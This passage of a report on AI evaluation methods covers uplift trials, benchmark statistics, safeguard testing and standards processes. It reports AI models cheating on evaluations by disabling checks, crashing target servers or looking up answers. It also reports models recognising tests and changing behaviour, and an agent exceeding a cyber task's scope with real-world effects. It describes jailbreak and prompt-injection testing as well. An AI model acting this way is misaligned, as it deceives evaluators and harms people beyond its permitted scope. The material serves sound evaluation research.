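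Much of the eight-month lag rests on benchmark results that outsiders cannot readily reproduce. GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by 33 to 39 percentage points on the hacking benchmark, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, but by no more than seven on any of the other six benchmarks. CAISI built PortBench and has not released it, and the ARC-AGI-2 set is also closed to the public. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score on the hacking benchmark from a subset of the tasks.

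CAISI replies that it committed to the benchmarks before seeing the results. This rules out picking the tests on which DeepSeek did badly, though a suite fixed in advance can still favour one side. A better defence is that if a model has seen public questions in training, a gap should appear on closed tests. The mathematics competitions are also now too easy to separate the best models. CAISI has promised a fuller description of PortBench, which would let outsiders judge whether it measures general skill.

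CAISI seems to have tried to test Chinese models fairly. It ran GLM-5.2's mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai supplied, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. It has also reported changes in China's favour. In 2025, it found DeepSeek's models behind American ones on both cost and performance, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks.

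The best check on CAISI's cyber result is a separate analysis by UK AISI, which also found that GLM-5.2 performed like Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks and more like the older Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks. That put it four to seven months behind the frontier. UK AISI works closely with CAISI, so it isn't a disinterested party, but its agreement makes it unlikely that CAISI's result came from a quirk of the American tests.

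Small differences in scores still deserve little weight. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's early July assessment and 24% in the joint assessment two weeks later.

### Whether the model helps a person

Scale AI's chemistry benchmark, DualChem, attempts to measure uplift with questions alone. Experts chose questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, and PhD-level reviewers checked them. The questions could come from a chemist doing legitimate work, whereas earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, told FedScoop that the team wanted to know how much uplift a novice could get from a model.

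However, the benchmark tests models without a novice using them. If a procedure depended on six answers from a model with the top score of 67%, and the errors were independent, all six would be right only about 9% of the time. A trained chemist would notice some of the errors and ask again, but a novice might not. The same score could therefore mean considerable uplift for the chemist and very little for the novice.

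The direct way to measure uplift is a randomised trial. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the model, give both groups the same task, and compare the results. NIST's draft guideline on evaluating uplift, SP 2400-801, is still open for comment, so practice is not settled. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a separate draft for tests that involve only models.

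What a trial measures depends on which tools the comparison group may use. If the group has only books and a search engine, the trial measures what AI adds to older tools, although search engines now often give AI-written answers. If it has last year's model, the trial measures what the new release adds. For an open-weight model, the most useful comparison is probably the strongest model that people can already download, since they would still have that model if the new one were withheld. But a centre that compares each model only with its predecessor could miss a danger that grows gradually. Five releases that each add five percentage points add 25 in total, and an ordinary trial would be unlikely to detect any one of these increases.

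Participants should resemble the people the evaluators are worried about. Novices may gain the most from a model, but trained scientists are more likely to be able to finish a dangerous project. Neither group of volunteers has a real attacker's motivation or months of free time. Participants also need practice with the model before the trial, because otherwise they may do poorly only because they don't know how to use it.

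Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use a proxy, a harmless task that needs similar skills. The proxy might be a routine laboratory procedure with safe materials, or a written plan that experts grade. Written plans cost little, but they don't test the manual skills that beginners often lack. In both cases, researchers have to argue that people who do better on the proxy would also do better on the real task, because the trial itself cannot test this.

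A count of participants who finished the task is easy to interpret, but it leaves out information about those who almost finished. Researchers can also record the number of steps completed, the time taken and the serious errors, using graders who do not know which group each participant was in. They should name the main outcome in advance, because if they measure ten independent outcomes at the usual 5% significance level, the chance that at least one looks significant by luck is about 40%.

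### How many people a trial needs

Suppose that 30% of people succeed without the model and researchers want to detect a rise to 45%. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.30 and p₂ = 0.45, the term in square brackets is 0.21 + 0.2475 = 0.4575, and the squared difference is 0.0225. The result is about 160 people per group, or 320 in all.

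Cheating by participants makes this worse. If a third of the comparison group secretly use the model on their phones, that group's success rate rises to 35% and the measured difference shrinks to ten percentage points. The trial would then need about 370 people per group.

With only 20 people per group, the same trial would have a power of about 17%, meaning it would miss a real rise from 30% to 45% roughly five times out of six. It would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the model raised success from 30% to about 70%.

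Suppose six out of 20 people succeed without the model in such a trial, and seven out of 20 succeed with it. The difference is five percentage points and is not significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about −24 to +34 points. This result is compatible with a model that doubles people's success rate and with one that lowers it, so it would not support a developer's claim that the model gives no meaningful uplift.

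If someone initially thought the 15-point rise was as likely as no effect, a null result from 20 people per group should lower their probability of the rise only slightly, from 50% to about 47%. A null result from 160 people per group should lower it to about 17%.

A small trial in which everyone fails is not very reassuring either. If none of 20 people using the model succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, which would be alarming for a task that could kill thousands. Developers who want to claim that uplift is small should set a limit in advance and report whether the whole confidence interval lies below it. A centre with $10 million a year could not run many trials of this size, so it would have to save them for models that had already done well on cheaper tests.

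### What safeguard tests can guarantee

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 show how much the result of a safeguard test depends on the wording of the requests. The model refused most of 30 clearly malicious requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 published jailbreaks. It never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which require working attacks but are not worded in an openly malicious way. Testing only the clearly malicious requests would have made GLM-5.2's safeguards look far stronger than they are.

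The model answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. CAISI graded the answers for compliance and detail but not for accuracy, so a detailed wrong answer scored the same as a detailed correct one. The result is therefore evidence about the model's safeguards, but only weak evidence about uplift.

GLM-5.2 did better against prompt injections hidden in emails and documents. None of 31 published attacks worked. CAISI also used an automated system that repeatedly generated new attacks, and the model resisted these for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American ones.

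Safeguards matter much less once people can download a model and edit or retrain it to remove its refusals. CAISI did not test altered versions, and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily somebody could misuse the model. For an open-weight release, evaluators should probably assume the safeguards will fail and estimate risk from capability and uplift.

The successor, GLM-5.3, drew sharper criticism. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and that the same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the tests, so somebody else needs to repeat the comparison.

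Could a developer ever prove that its safeguards will hold? In June 2026, NIST announced a proof by one of its senior scientists, Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust". Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem about the limits of mathematical proof. The main version rests on these assumptions:

- The system accepts text of any length and has unlimited computing power.
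- A policy blocks an infinite set of prompts. Vassilev shows that the set is infinite by adding harmless padding to a blocked prompt, which makes a longer one.
- A checker accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify.
- A program can go through the blocked prompts one by one. The proof uses this assumption without stating it separately.

The theorem is that for every such checker there is a true statement about the blocked prompts that it cannot verify, whatever proof it is given.

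The statement is "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a blocked prompt. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement must be true of infinitely many blocked prompts. If the checker could verify it for one of them, somebody could write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all proofs until it finds a verified case, then outputs that x. This program needs only a fixed set of instructions and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits. For a large enough n, the program is shorter than n bits, yet it outputs an x that the checker verified no program that short could output. The checker therefore never verifies the statement.

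This is a limit on what a checker can prove about the length of programs. Vassilev then concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this does not follow from the theorem, and Vassilev gives no separate proof. A filter that blocks every prompt is a counterexample, because it satisfies all the theorem's assumptions and yet no prompt evades it. Such a filter is useless, so an impossibility result about real safeguards would have to require that the system stay useful, and this theorem does not.

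Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of the harmful ones would in principle be a perfect filter. But nobody could compile that list, because Vassilev points out that there are not enough resources on Earth to test every prompt. This practical obstacle is a better reason than the theorem to doubt a developer's guarantee.

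NIST's advice does not depend on the theorem. The agency recommends constantly searching for new attacks, regularly updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make a new attack require more resources than attackers have. A centre can measure progress by reporting, for example, how many hours a skilled team needs to find a working jailbreak and whether that number rises after each update.

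### Misalignment

All of this assumes a person who wants to do harm. Danger can also come from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. CAISSI says it focuses on "demonstrable risks", but misalignment is hard to demonstrate before it does damage.

UK AISI came across an example by accident. On 28 July 2026, during a routine cyber evaluation, its security staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, as its *Incident Report* describes. The institute was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had been told to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the task in nine of 43 runs, with effects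 on real people and organisations.

The model misbehaved in nine of 43 runs (21%), but that rate is not an estimate of how often it misbehaves in ordinary use, where the safeguards are on and few users ask it to break into a network. The incident shows that the behaviour can happen, and that a capability test can yield evidence about alignment if somebody monitors what the agent does as well as whether it reaches the goal.

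Showing that a model is not misaligned is much harder. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) attempts this with an argument built on eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from less severe misalignment. The evidence includes experience with earlier models and with models the company deliberately trained to behave badly. Anthropic lists several weaknesses in the argument, including that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

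METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

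If METR is right, most of the reassurance comes from the part of the argument that will weaken as models improve. The review was fairly light, as Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. The company could also have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. METR had much wider access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. A government centre that saw only what companies chose to write down would be in the weaker position, like Jurkovic and colleagues.

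With proper access, a centre could already instruct a model to evade monitoring and see whether it succeeds, which would give some idea of what a misaligned model might manage. It could also plant examples of bad behaviour in an agent's records and count how many the developer's monitors catch, and watch agents during long, realistic tasks for actions that nobody asked for.

The last of these is a weak test for rare behaviour. If a model does nothing wrong in 1,000 runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 in every million uses. Even that limit assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which is doubtful because models can sometimes detect a test and change their behaviour to pass it.

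A centre could also test methods for detecting hidden aims in models. One team would train some models with a secret aim and others without, and outside auditors would try to tell them apart. NIST has the experience to do this because it ran a very similar contest for backdoors in TrojAI. As in TrojAI, good results might not carry over to other models. Auditors who found every planted aim might still miss one that arose by accident in training.

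## Checking that a test result can be relied on

A robustness score, an estimate of lost service and a finding of uplift can all go wrong in the same ways. The test may not measure the property it claims to measure. The result may vary too much by chance to support a decision, the AI system may have found a shortcut to a high score, or a second laboratory may get a different result. A centre should check for these faults in roughly that order, because there is little point in measuring the wrong thing more precisely.

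### What a safety score measures

HELM Safety ranks language models by their average score on five benchmarks, and people commonly read that average as a measure of safety. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) checked whether part of it measures a single property, a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Four of the five benchmarks seemed to be about refusal. On three of those, almost every model passed almost every item, so the scores hardly separated the models. That left HarmBench, where the average pass rate was 67%.

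Of the 398 HarmBench items the team analysed, 199 are direct harmful requests, 99 place such a request inside a longer scenario, and 100 ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text. A model would score 75% if it reproduced all the copyrighted text but refused every other request, or if it reproduced none of the text but complied with a third of the other requests. The second model would probably be far more dangerous.

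A single underlying tendency to refuse does not seem to explain all the results. Stewart and colleagues fitted equations to four-fifths of a table showing which items each of 81 models passed, then used them to predict the rest. The best equation with one refusal score per model gave the actual outcomes a geometric mean probability of about 72%. An equation with separate scores for the three kinds of item reached 77%, despite having fewer adjustable parameters. The exact structure is uncertain because the group of models is small and some are closely related.

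Many other benchmarks have similar problems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% came with any evidence that the test measured what it was meant to measure. Pairs of experts who reviewed the same paper agreed only moderately well, so these percentages are approximate.

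Another weakness of safety benchmarks is that many rely on isolated, single exchanges with a model, as did 68% of those surveyed in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026). *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites Gringras's finding that results on one safety benchmark hardly generalise to others, and a finding by Ren and colleagues that many safety scores rise closely with general capability. These findings are hard to reconcile, since benchmarks that all track capability should give similar results, but the two studies may cover different sets of benchmarks. Either way, a buyer cannot infer much from the fact that a benchmark is called a safety benchmark.

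A test can also measure a real skill that falls short of what users need. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real software faults and accepts any fix that passes automated tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of the software reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing who had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for the reviewers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human fixes that the projects had adopted. The models were from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to comments, so current models may do better.

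The same kind of comparison would work for the emergency line. The city could check whether the hospital later found an emergency for calls that the system ranked highly in a test.

ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a NIST draft, AI 200-2, that could prevent some of these problems. An organisation following the draft's method starts with the concepts it wants to measure, then builds tests to produce data on each.

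### How precise the number is

Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Even when testers report an uncertainty, they often don't make clear what it applies to. In February 2026, NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3) distinguished benchmark accuracy, which is how well a system does on the particular items in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider class of similar items that the test represents.

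Suppose a city plays 500 recorded calls to its emergency system, which ranks 70% of them correctly. If each right answer counts as 1 and each wrong one as 0, the variance of the answers is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Suppose that 0.15 of this comes from differences between calls, because some are harder than others. The other 0.06 comes from the system giving different answers when it hears the same call again. If testers run each call k times, the standard errors are:

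- for the wider class of calls: √((0.15 + 0.06/k) / 500)
- for these 500 calls: √(0.06 / (500k))

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score.

| Test | Answers to score | Error for the wider class | Error for these items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 calls, 1 run each | 500 | 2.05 points | 1.10 points |
| 500 calls, 10 runs each | 5,000 | 1.77 points | 0.35 points |
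| 5,000 calls, 1 run each | 5,000 | 0.65 points | 0.35 points |

Running the same 500 calls ten times barely improves the estimate for the wider class. The repeats average out the system's inconsistency, but they can't correct the estimate if those calls happen to be easier than usual. Even with unlimited runs, the error would still be 1.73 points. Collecting the 5,000 answers from 5,000 different calls instead cuts it to 0.65. Repeated runs are still needed to find out whether a system is right every time.

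A reader who wants to know about the wider class can draw the wrong conclusion if a tester reports the smaller error. Suppose two systems score three points apart after ten runs each. The standard error of the difference is about 0.5 points for these 500 calls and 2.5 points for the wider class. One system is almost certainly better on these recordings, but the test has not shown that it will be better on next year's calls. NIST notes that this can happen with real models. The 2.5-point figure is based on the assumption that the two systems' errors are unrelated. If the same calls are hard for both, part of the variation cancels, so testers should calculate the error from the call-by-call differences.

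Extra items help only if they are really new. A tester could make 500 recordings by wording each of 50 calls in ten ways. If the wording made no difference to how hard a call was, the error for the wider class would be 5.6 points, nearly three times the error with 500 separate calls.

The formulas also assume that the items are a random sample of the wider class. Only 17% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used any random sampling, and 12% relied entirely on data that happened to be available. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score does not predict how a model will handle harder ones. Adding more questions from the same exam would make the score more precise, but it would still not predict performance on harder numbers.

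AI 800-3 also tests a regression method, the generalised linear mixed model, which estimates models' abilities and test items' difficulties much as CAISI did when it combined DeepSeek's scores. NIST applied it to 22 models on three benchmarks and got similar scores with narrower confidence intervals, but the method requires more assumptions about the data.

The method can also help a tester decide between adding questions and repeating existing ones. The tested models averaged about 83% on two sets of questions, one about simple tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. The models answered each table question fairly consistently, but some questions were much harder than others, so a tester would gain most from adding questions. Their answers about arguments varied more from run to run, so repeating those questions would help more than repeating the table questions.

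Standard errors do not account for mistakes in the answer key. Epoch AI, a research group, once estimated that 5–10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. It called that rate relatively low, but the rate is several times larger than the standard errors in the example. Mistakes in the key distort some other measurements even more. For example, an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the key is wrong. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that nearly all agents' predictability scores on τ-bench, the simulated airline service, improved once the researchers removed tasks with grading errors.

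### Cheating, leaked questions and test awareness

Even a precise score on a good test can mislead if the system cheated. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe cheating that CAISI found in the records of its own past tests. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it. Some models found published answers on the internet. Others satisfied the automatic scoring without doing the task, for example by disabling checks or by crashing a server they were supposed to attack through a particular flaw.

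Cheating was rare on two public benchmarks. Models succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. On SWE-bench Verified, they did so by looking up solutions in at least 0.1% of runs and by exploiting the scoring in at least 0.2%. But the rate was at least 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, in which models must exploit known software flaws. At that rate, a fifth of the successes of a model that scored 24% would be false. Some models may also cheat more readily than others, in which case a ranking would partly measure their tendency to cheat.

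Models can also be exposed to test questions during training. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* called the benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Frontier models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited that benchmark for flaws too.

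Such a fast rise could come from better models, leaked tasks or both, and a tester cannot tell which from the public score alone. To investigate, the tester can write new tasks of the same kind and difficulty and compare scores on the old and new sets. With 500 tasks in each set and the variances from the emergency-line example, a gap of less than about six points could be due to chance. Matching the difficulty is the hard part, and if the new tasks are harder, that alone might explain a gap.

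A harder problem is that a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, warns in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that behaviour may shift when something in the input suggests an evaluation. Evaluators can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, and NAAIMES asks them to report any they find. But a model that makes no such remark may still have recognised the test, and measuring this unspoken awareness remains an open research problem.

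Testers can run the same task in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one as close to ordinary use as they can make it. A difference in behaviour would be good evidence that the model recognised the obvious test, but rare behaviour takes many runs to measure. If a model misbehaved in 1% of realistic runs and 0.2% of obvious tests, testers would need about 1,500 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they found no difference, the model might still have recognised both versions as tests.

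### Reading the transcripts

A transcript is the full record of what a model read, wrote and did during a test. Reading transcripts is the most direct way to catch cheating, but long agent tests produce far more text than people can read, and a small sample is unlikely to contain rare events. If models cheat in 0.3% of runs, someone who reads 100 transcripts chosen at random has a 74% chance of finding no cheating.

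CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends having AI models read everything and people check what the models flag. CAISI began with AI reviewers that flagged too much, because people could discard false alarms later but could not recover cases the reviewers had missed. It combined the judgments of several models and gave them the intended solutions so that they could spot tasks solved in unusual ways.

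Some invented numbers show how much work this saves. Suppose 30 of 10,000 runs involve cheating, and the AI reviewers catch 90% of these and wrongly flag 2% of honest runs. People then have to read about 226 transcripts instead of 10,000. Only 27 of the 226 contain cheating, and the reviewers miss the other three cases. Testers can estimate how many cases the AI reviewers miss only if people also label some transcripts that the reviewers did not flag.

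Transcripts can also reveal faults in the test itself. CAISI found that its instructions for CVE-Bench banned models from looking up more information about a flaw, although a human researcher would normally download the program's source code. The new instructions allow this, and they count a crashed server as a failure. CAISI also decided to run coding tests offline, and to let models in cyber tests install software and reach only approved websites. Tighter limits prevent more cheating, but they also make the test less realistic, because a real attacker can use the whole internet.

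The Princeton researchers used transcripts to look for harm that doesn't show up in accuracy scores. In the airline tests, they found that agents most often broke the rules by making wrong charges and refunds. They want NIST to treat the release of transcripts as a precondition for judging an agent's safety, but NIST's draft guidance on benchmark tests lists it only as an emerging practice.

### Rules for running a test

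NIST published that guidance, AI 800-2, as a draft in January 2026. It covers automated benchmark evaluations in three parts: defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST took comments until 31 March and had apparently not issued a final version by early December.

The draft asks evaluators to qualify their claims and to account for both sources of variation in AI 800-3, the sampling of items and the model's varying answers. The Princeton researchers think the draft focuses too much on capability. They want it to make repeated runs a basic requirement instead of letting testers weigh them against cost. Requiring repeated runs makes sense for a test of consistency, but a test of average accuracy usually gains more from new items than from repeated runs.

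NAAIMES based its own guidance on AI 800-2 and added advice for independent evaluators, who often have to try several prompts to get a model's best performance. If an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts on the same 500 calls and reports the best result, random variation between runs will typically inflate the score by about two points. To avoid this, NAAIMES advises using 70–80% of the items to choose the prompt and settings, and calculating the final score only from the rest.

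That separation removes the bias but makes the score less precise. If only 100 to 150 of the 500 calls are left for the final score, its standard error for the wider class rises from about 2 points to between 3.7 and 4.6. NAAIMES describes its percentages as a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with few items would probably do better to use a smaller share of them to choose the prompt.

NAAIMES recommends comparing an AI model's grades with human grades on a representative sample of answers. It also warns that automating grading can lead evaluators to favour properties that a machine can easily score. For example, evaluators of a system for an emergency line might test whether it picks the right priority code but not whether its summary would help a dispatcher.

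### Withheld questions

Contamination is easiest to prevent if developers never see the questions. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, launched in July, works this way (NIST, 2026). Organisations give NIST an unpublished dataset and a task to perform on it. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs all of them on the same data with the same scoring. It plans to publish each model's name and scores, with measures of uncertainty.

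The programme started with three tests and results from one example model. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists them:

| Test | Trials | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices) | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events in images | 3,000 | Detection cost function, which weighs missed events against false alarms |

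NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks and datasets. For now, its *FAQs* warn readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks. Secrecy keeps the questions out of training data, but it does not make three tests representative of other tasks and data. Developers can also adapt to a secret test by submitting many versions of a model and keeping the one that scores best, so a programme like this needs to limit submissions.

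The main drawback of withholding a test is that outsiders cannot inspect its questions to check whether the answer key is right or whether the tasks match the title. Stewart and colleagues could examine HarmBench because its items and detailed results were public. When somebody found a loophole in SWE-bench that exposed solutions, outsiders could work out how it had affected the rankings because other testers had posted their transcripts. If those tests had been secret, their owners would have had to find the faults alone, and they would have had some incentive not to look very hard.

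A centre can reduce this problem without publishing the whole test. CAISI suggests sharing data on a representative subset of tasks while keeping the rest back. Even a small random sample is useful for checking quality. If 10% of the items in a large test were flawed, a random sample of 50 would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one of them. The centre could also publish a table showing which models passed which numbered items. Stewart and colleagues' initial analysis needed only such a table, so outsiders could check, without reading any questions, whether a single score was justified. Outside experts could review the remaining items under a confidentiality agreement.

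Withheld questions can also leak during a test, because a developer that hosts its own model can see what evaluators send to it. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes Google's attempt to prevent this. Its Gemini Flash Lite model was tested on the evaluators' questions inside a protected computing environment, where Google could not see the questions and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the non-profit OpenMined took part. According to NIST, CAISI also has a research agreement with OpenMined.

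This could be very useful to a centre that tests for dangerous capabilities, because its questions may be sensitive. But the pilot ran on Google's own cloud service, so a sceptical evaluator would want to see it work on another provider's. Outside readers also still have to trust that the hidden questions were good.

### Repeating the test elsewhere

The distinction in AI 800-3 shows how closely the results should agree when a second laboratory repeats a test. If both laboratories run the same 500 emergency calls once each, their scores should be within about three points of each other 95% of the time. If the second laboratory collects its own 500 calls, the range widens to about six points. A larger gap suggests the laboratories used different set-ups or drew their calls from different populations.

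Set-ups differ more often than is apparent from published scores. CAISI learned from other evaluators' transcripts that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while they ran it without. It had to learn this from transcripts because the benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify whether to allow access. NAAIMES warns that the company hosting a model can also affect the result, for example by compressing the model to save computing power or limiting how much text it can read at once. Evaluators should therefore record the host and the scoring code with the rest of the set-up. Some variation will remain even if everything matches, because models can give different answers even when testers turn off the deliberate randomness.

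Two laboratories can get the same result and both be wrong. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can reproduce the same score every time while leaving out much of what it should cover. If two laboratories ran HarmBench and both got 75%, neither would know from the score whether the model was weak on copyright or on a more serious harm. The check is stronger if the second laboratory writes its own test items for the same property, though this costs more and the results will differ more by chance.

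Government institutes have started to make such comparisons easier. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint results for Kimi K3 with 95% confidence intervals, so other laboratories can judge whether their own results are compatible. CAISI founded the international network in November 2024, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) announced the network's first agreed practices in February. Longer guidance followed in July.

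The network's guidance leaves out most of the tests that matter for dangerous capabilities, including safeguard tests, uplift studies and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It refers readers elsewhere for methods specific to agents. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network's next practices will focus particularly on agents.

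Members have also discussed how much evaluators should publish. The Canadian AI Safety Institute argues that they should be open about a test's purpose and method but withhold sensitive details, such as datasets on weapons or cyberattacks and insights into jailbreaks. Any laboratory could then repeat the method, but only one with the withheld details could check the exact score. For the most dangerous subjects, that laboratory would probably have to be another government institute.

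## Taking a research result to a published standard and into use

A benchmark score is hard to use unless the tester reports its uncertainty. Evan Miller of Anthropic argued this for language models in November 2024, in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, and NIST took the idea further in AI 800-3. Neither document is binding. The idea has to pass through several organisations, most of which can drop it, before a city can cite a standard to require error bars from a supplier.

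| Stage | Who decides | Usual time | How a proposal dies there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research paper | The researchers and their reviewers | Months to two years | Nobody repeats or applies the work |
| NIST draft | NIST's managers | Six months to over a year | Staff leave or priorities change |
| Public comment | Anyone may comment, but NIST decides what to accept | Six weeks to three months | Objections persuade NIST to narrow or shelve it |
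| Final guideline | NIST | Six months to over a year | It stays a draft |
| Proposal to a standards body | Member countries, by vote | About three months | Too few countries vote for it or offer experts |
| Working drafts | Experts in a working group | One to two years | The experts cannot agree, or the editor leaves |
| Ballots | Member countries | About a year, including replies to comments | Too many countries vote against it |
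| Publication | Staff of the standards body | Weeks to months | Few die this late |
| Adoption | Buyers, regulators and companies | Years | Nobody refers to it |

The later stages follow the ISO and IEC process. ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. NIST has no fixed timetable for guidelines, so the times given here for NIST are rough estimates.

### From a paper to a guideline

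NIST decides for itself which findings to turn into guidelines. In January 2026, 14 months after Miller's paper, it included the idea of error bars in AI 800-2, its draft on automated benchmark tests.

NIST then asks for comments. It has allowed 90 days for its draft on uplift, but it allowed only 45 for an earlier outline on AI testing, from 29 July to 12 September 2025 (Akin Gump, *NIST Releases and Seeks Comments on Outline for AI Testing*, 2025). Short periods favour organisations with policy staff. A city that will one day buy an emergency-line system is much less likely to notice an open consultation. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, replied to the outline on the last day. Its comment, *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV* (Richards, 2025), praised NIST's process as a way to ground voluntary standards in industry expertise.

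NIST does not have to accept any comment or finish a draft. AI 800-2 apparently remained a draft eight months after its comment period ended, though the international network of government institutes had already drawn on it. A careful buyer will hesitate to cite a draft in a contract because NIST may still change it.

### From a guideline to an international standard

A finding can enter an international standard through a new project or a change to an existing one. For error bars, changing an existing project looks easier. NIST's March 2026 slides, *The International AI Standards Landscape*, list the agency's contributions to ISO/IEC 4213, on performance metrics for tasks such as classification, and to the 42119 series on testing AI. While a standard is still in draft, a country's delegation can propose a sentence requiring testers to report uncertainty, without the committee first having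 to approve a new project.

A full method for measuring resilience would need its own project. Two-thirds of the participating countries that vote must approve the project, and in a large committee at least five countries must each name an expert to work on it. The second condition stops proposals that have wide support but too few countries willing to help write them.

Experts then prepare drafts in a working group. ISO cancels projects that miss their deadlines unless they get an extension. More often, probably, a proposal survives in a weaker form. ISO standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. If some experts object to "testers shall report a 95% confidence interval", the group may reach agreement by changing "shall" to "should". The finding then appears in the published standard, but a supplier can ignore it and still claim to comply.

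Countries vote on the finished draft for 12 weeks. At least two-thirds of the participating countries' votes must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against. Abstentions do not count. If 30 participating countries vote and eight oppose the draft, it fails despite 73% support. The committee can then revise it and try again, or publish it as a technical specification or report, which carries less authority than a standard. If the committee makes technical changes after a successful vote, it holds a second vote lasting eight weeks.

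Blocking a proposal is a normal part of this work. NIST's slides invite people to "help form coalitions to push back on ill-founded work".

If NIST finished AI 800-2 in early 2027 and immediately proposed a new standard, ISO and IEC would probably publish it in 2030, more than five years after Miller's paper.

### The legal basis

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that uses other standards must explain why to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The Act also directs agencies to take part in standards bodies when this serves the public interest and fits their missions and budgets.

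Under OMB Circular A-119, last revised in 2016, a voluntary consensus standards body must be open to interested parties and balanced, so that no single interest dominates. It must also provide due process and a way to appeal, and decide by consensus, meaning general agreement but not necessarily unanimity.

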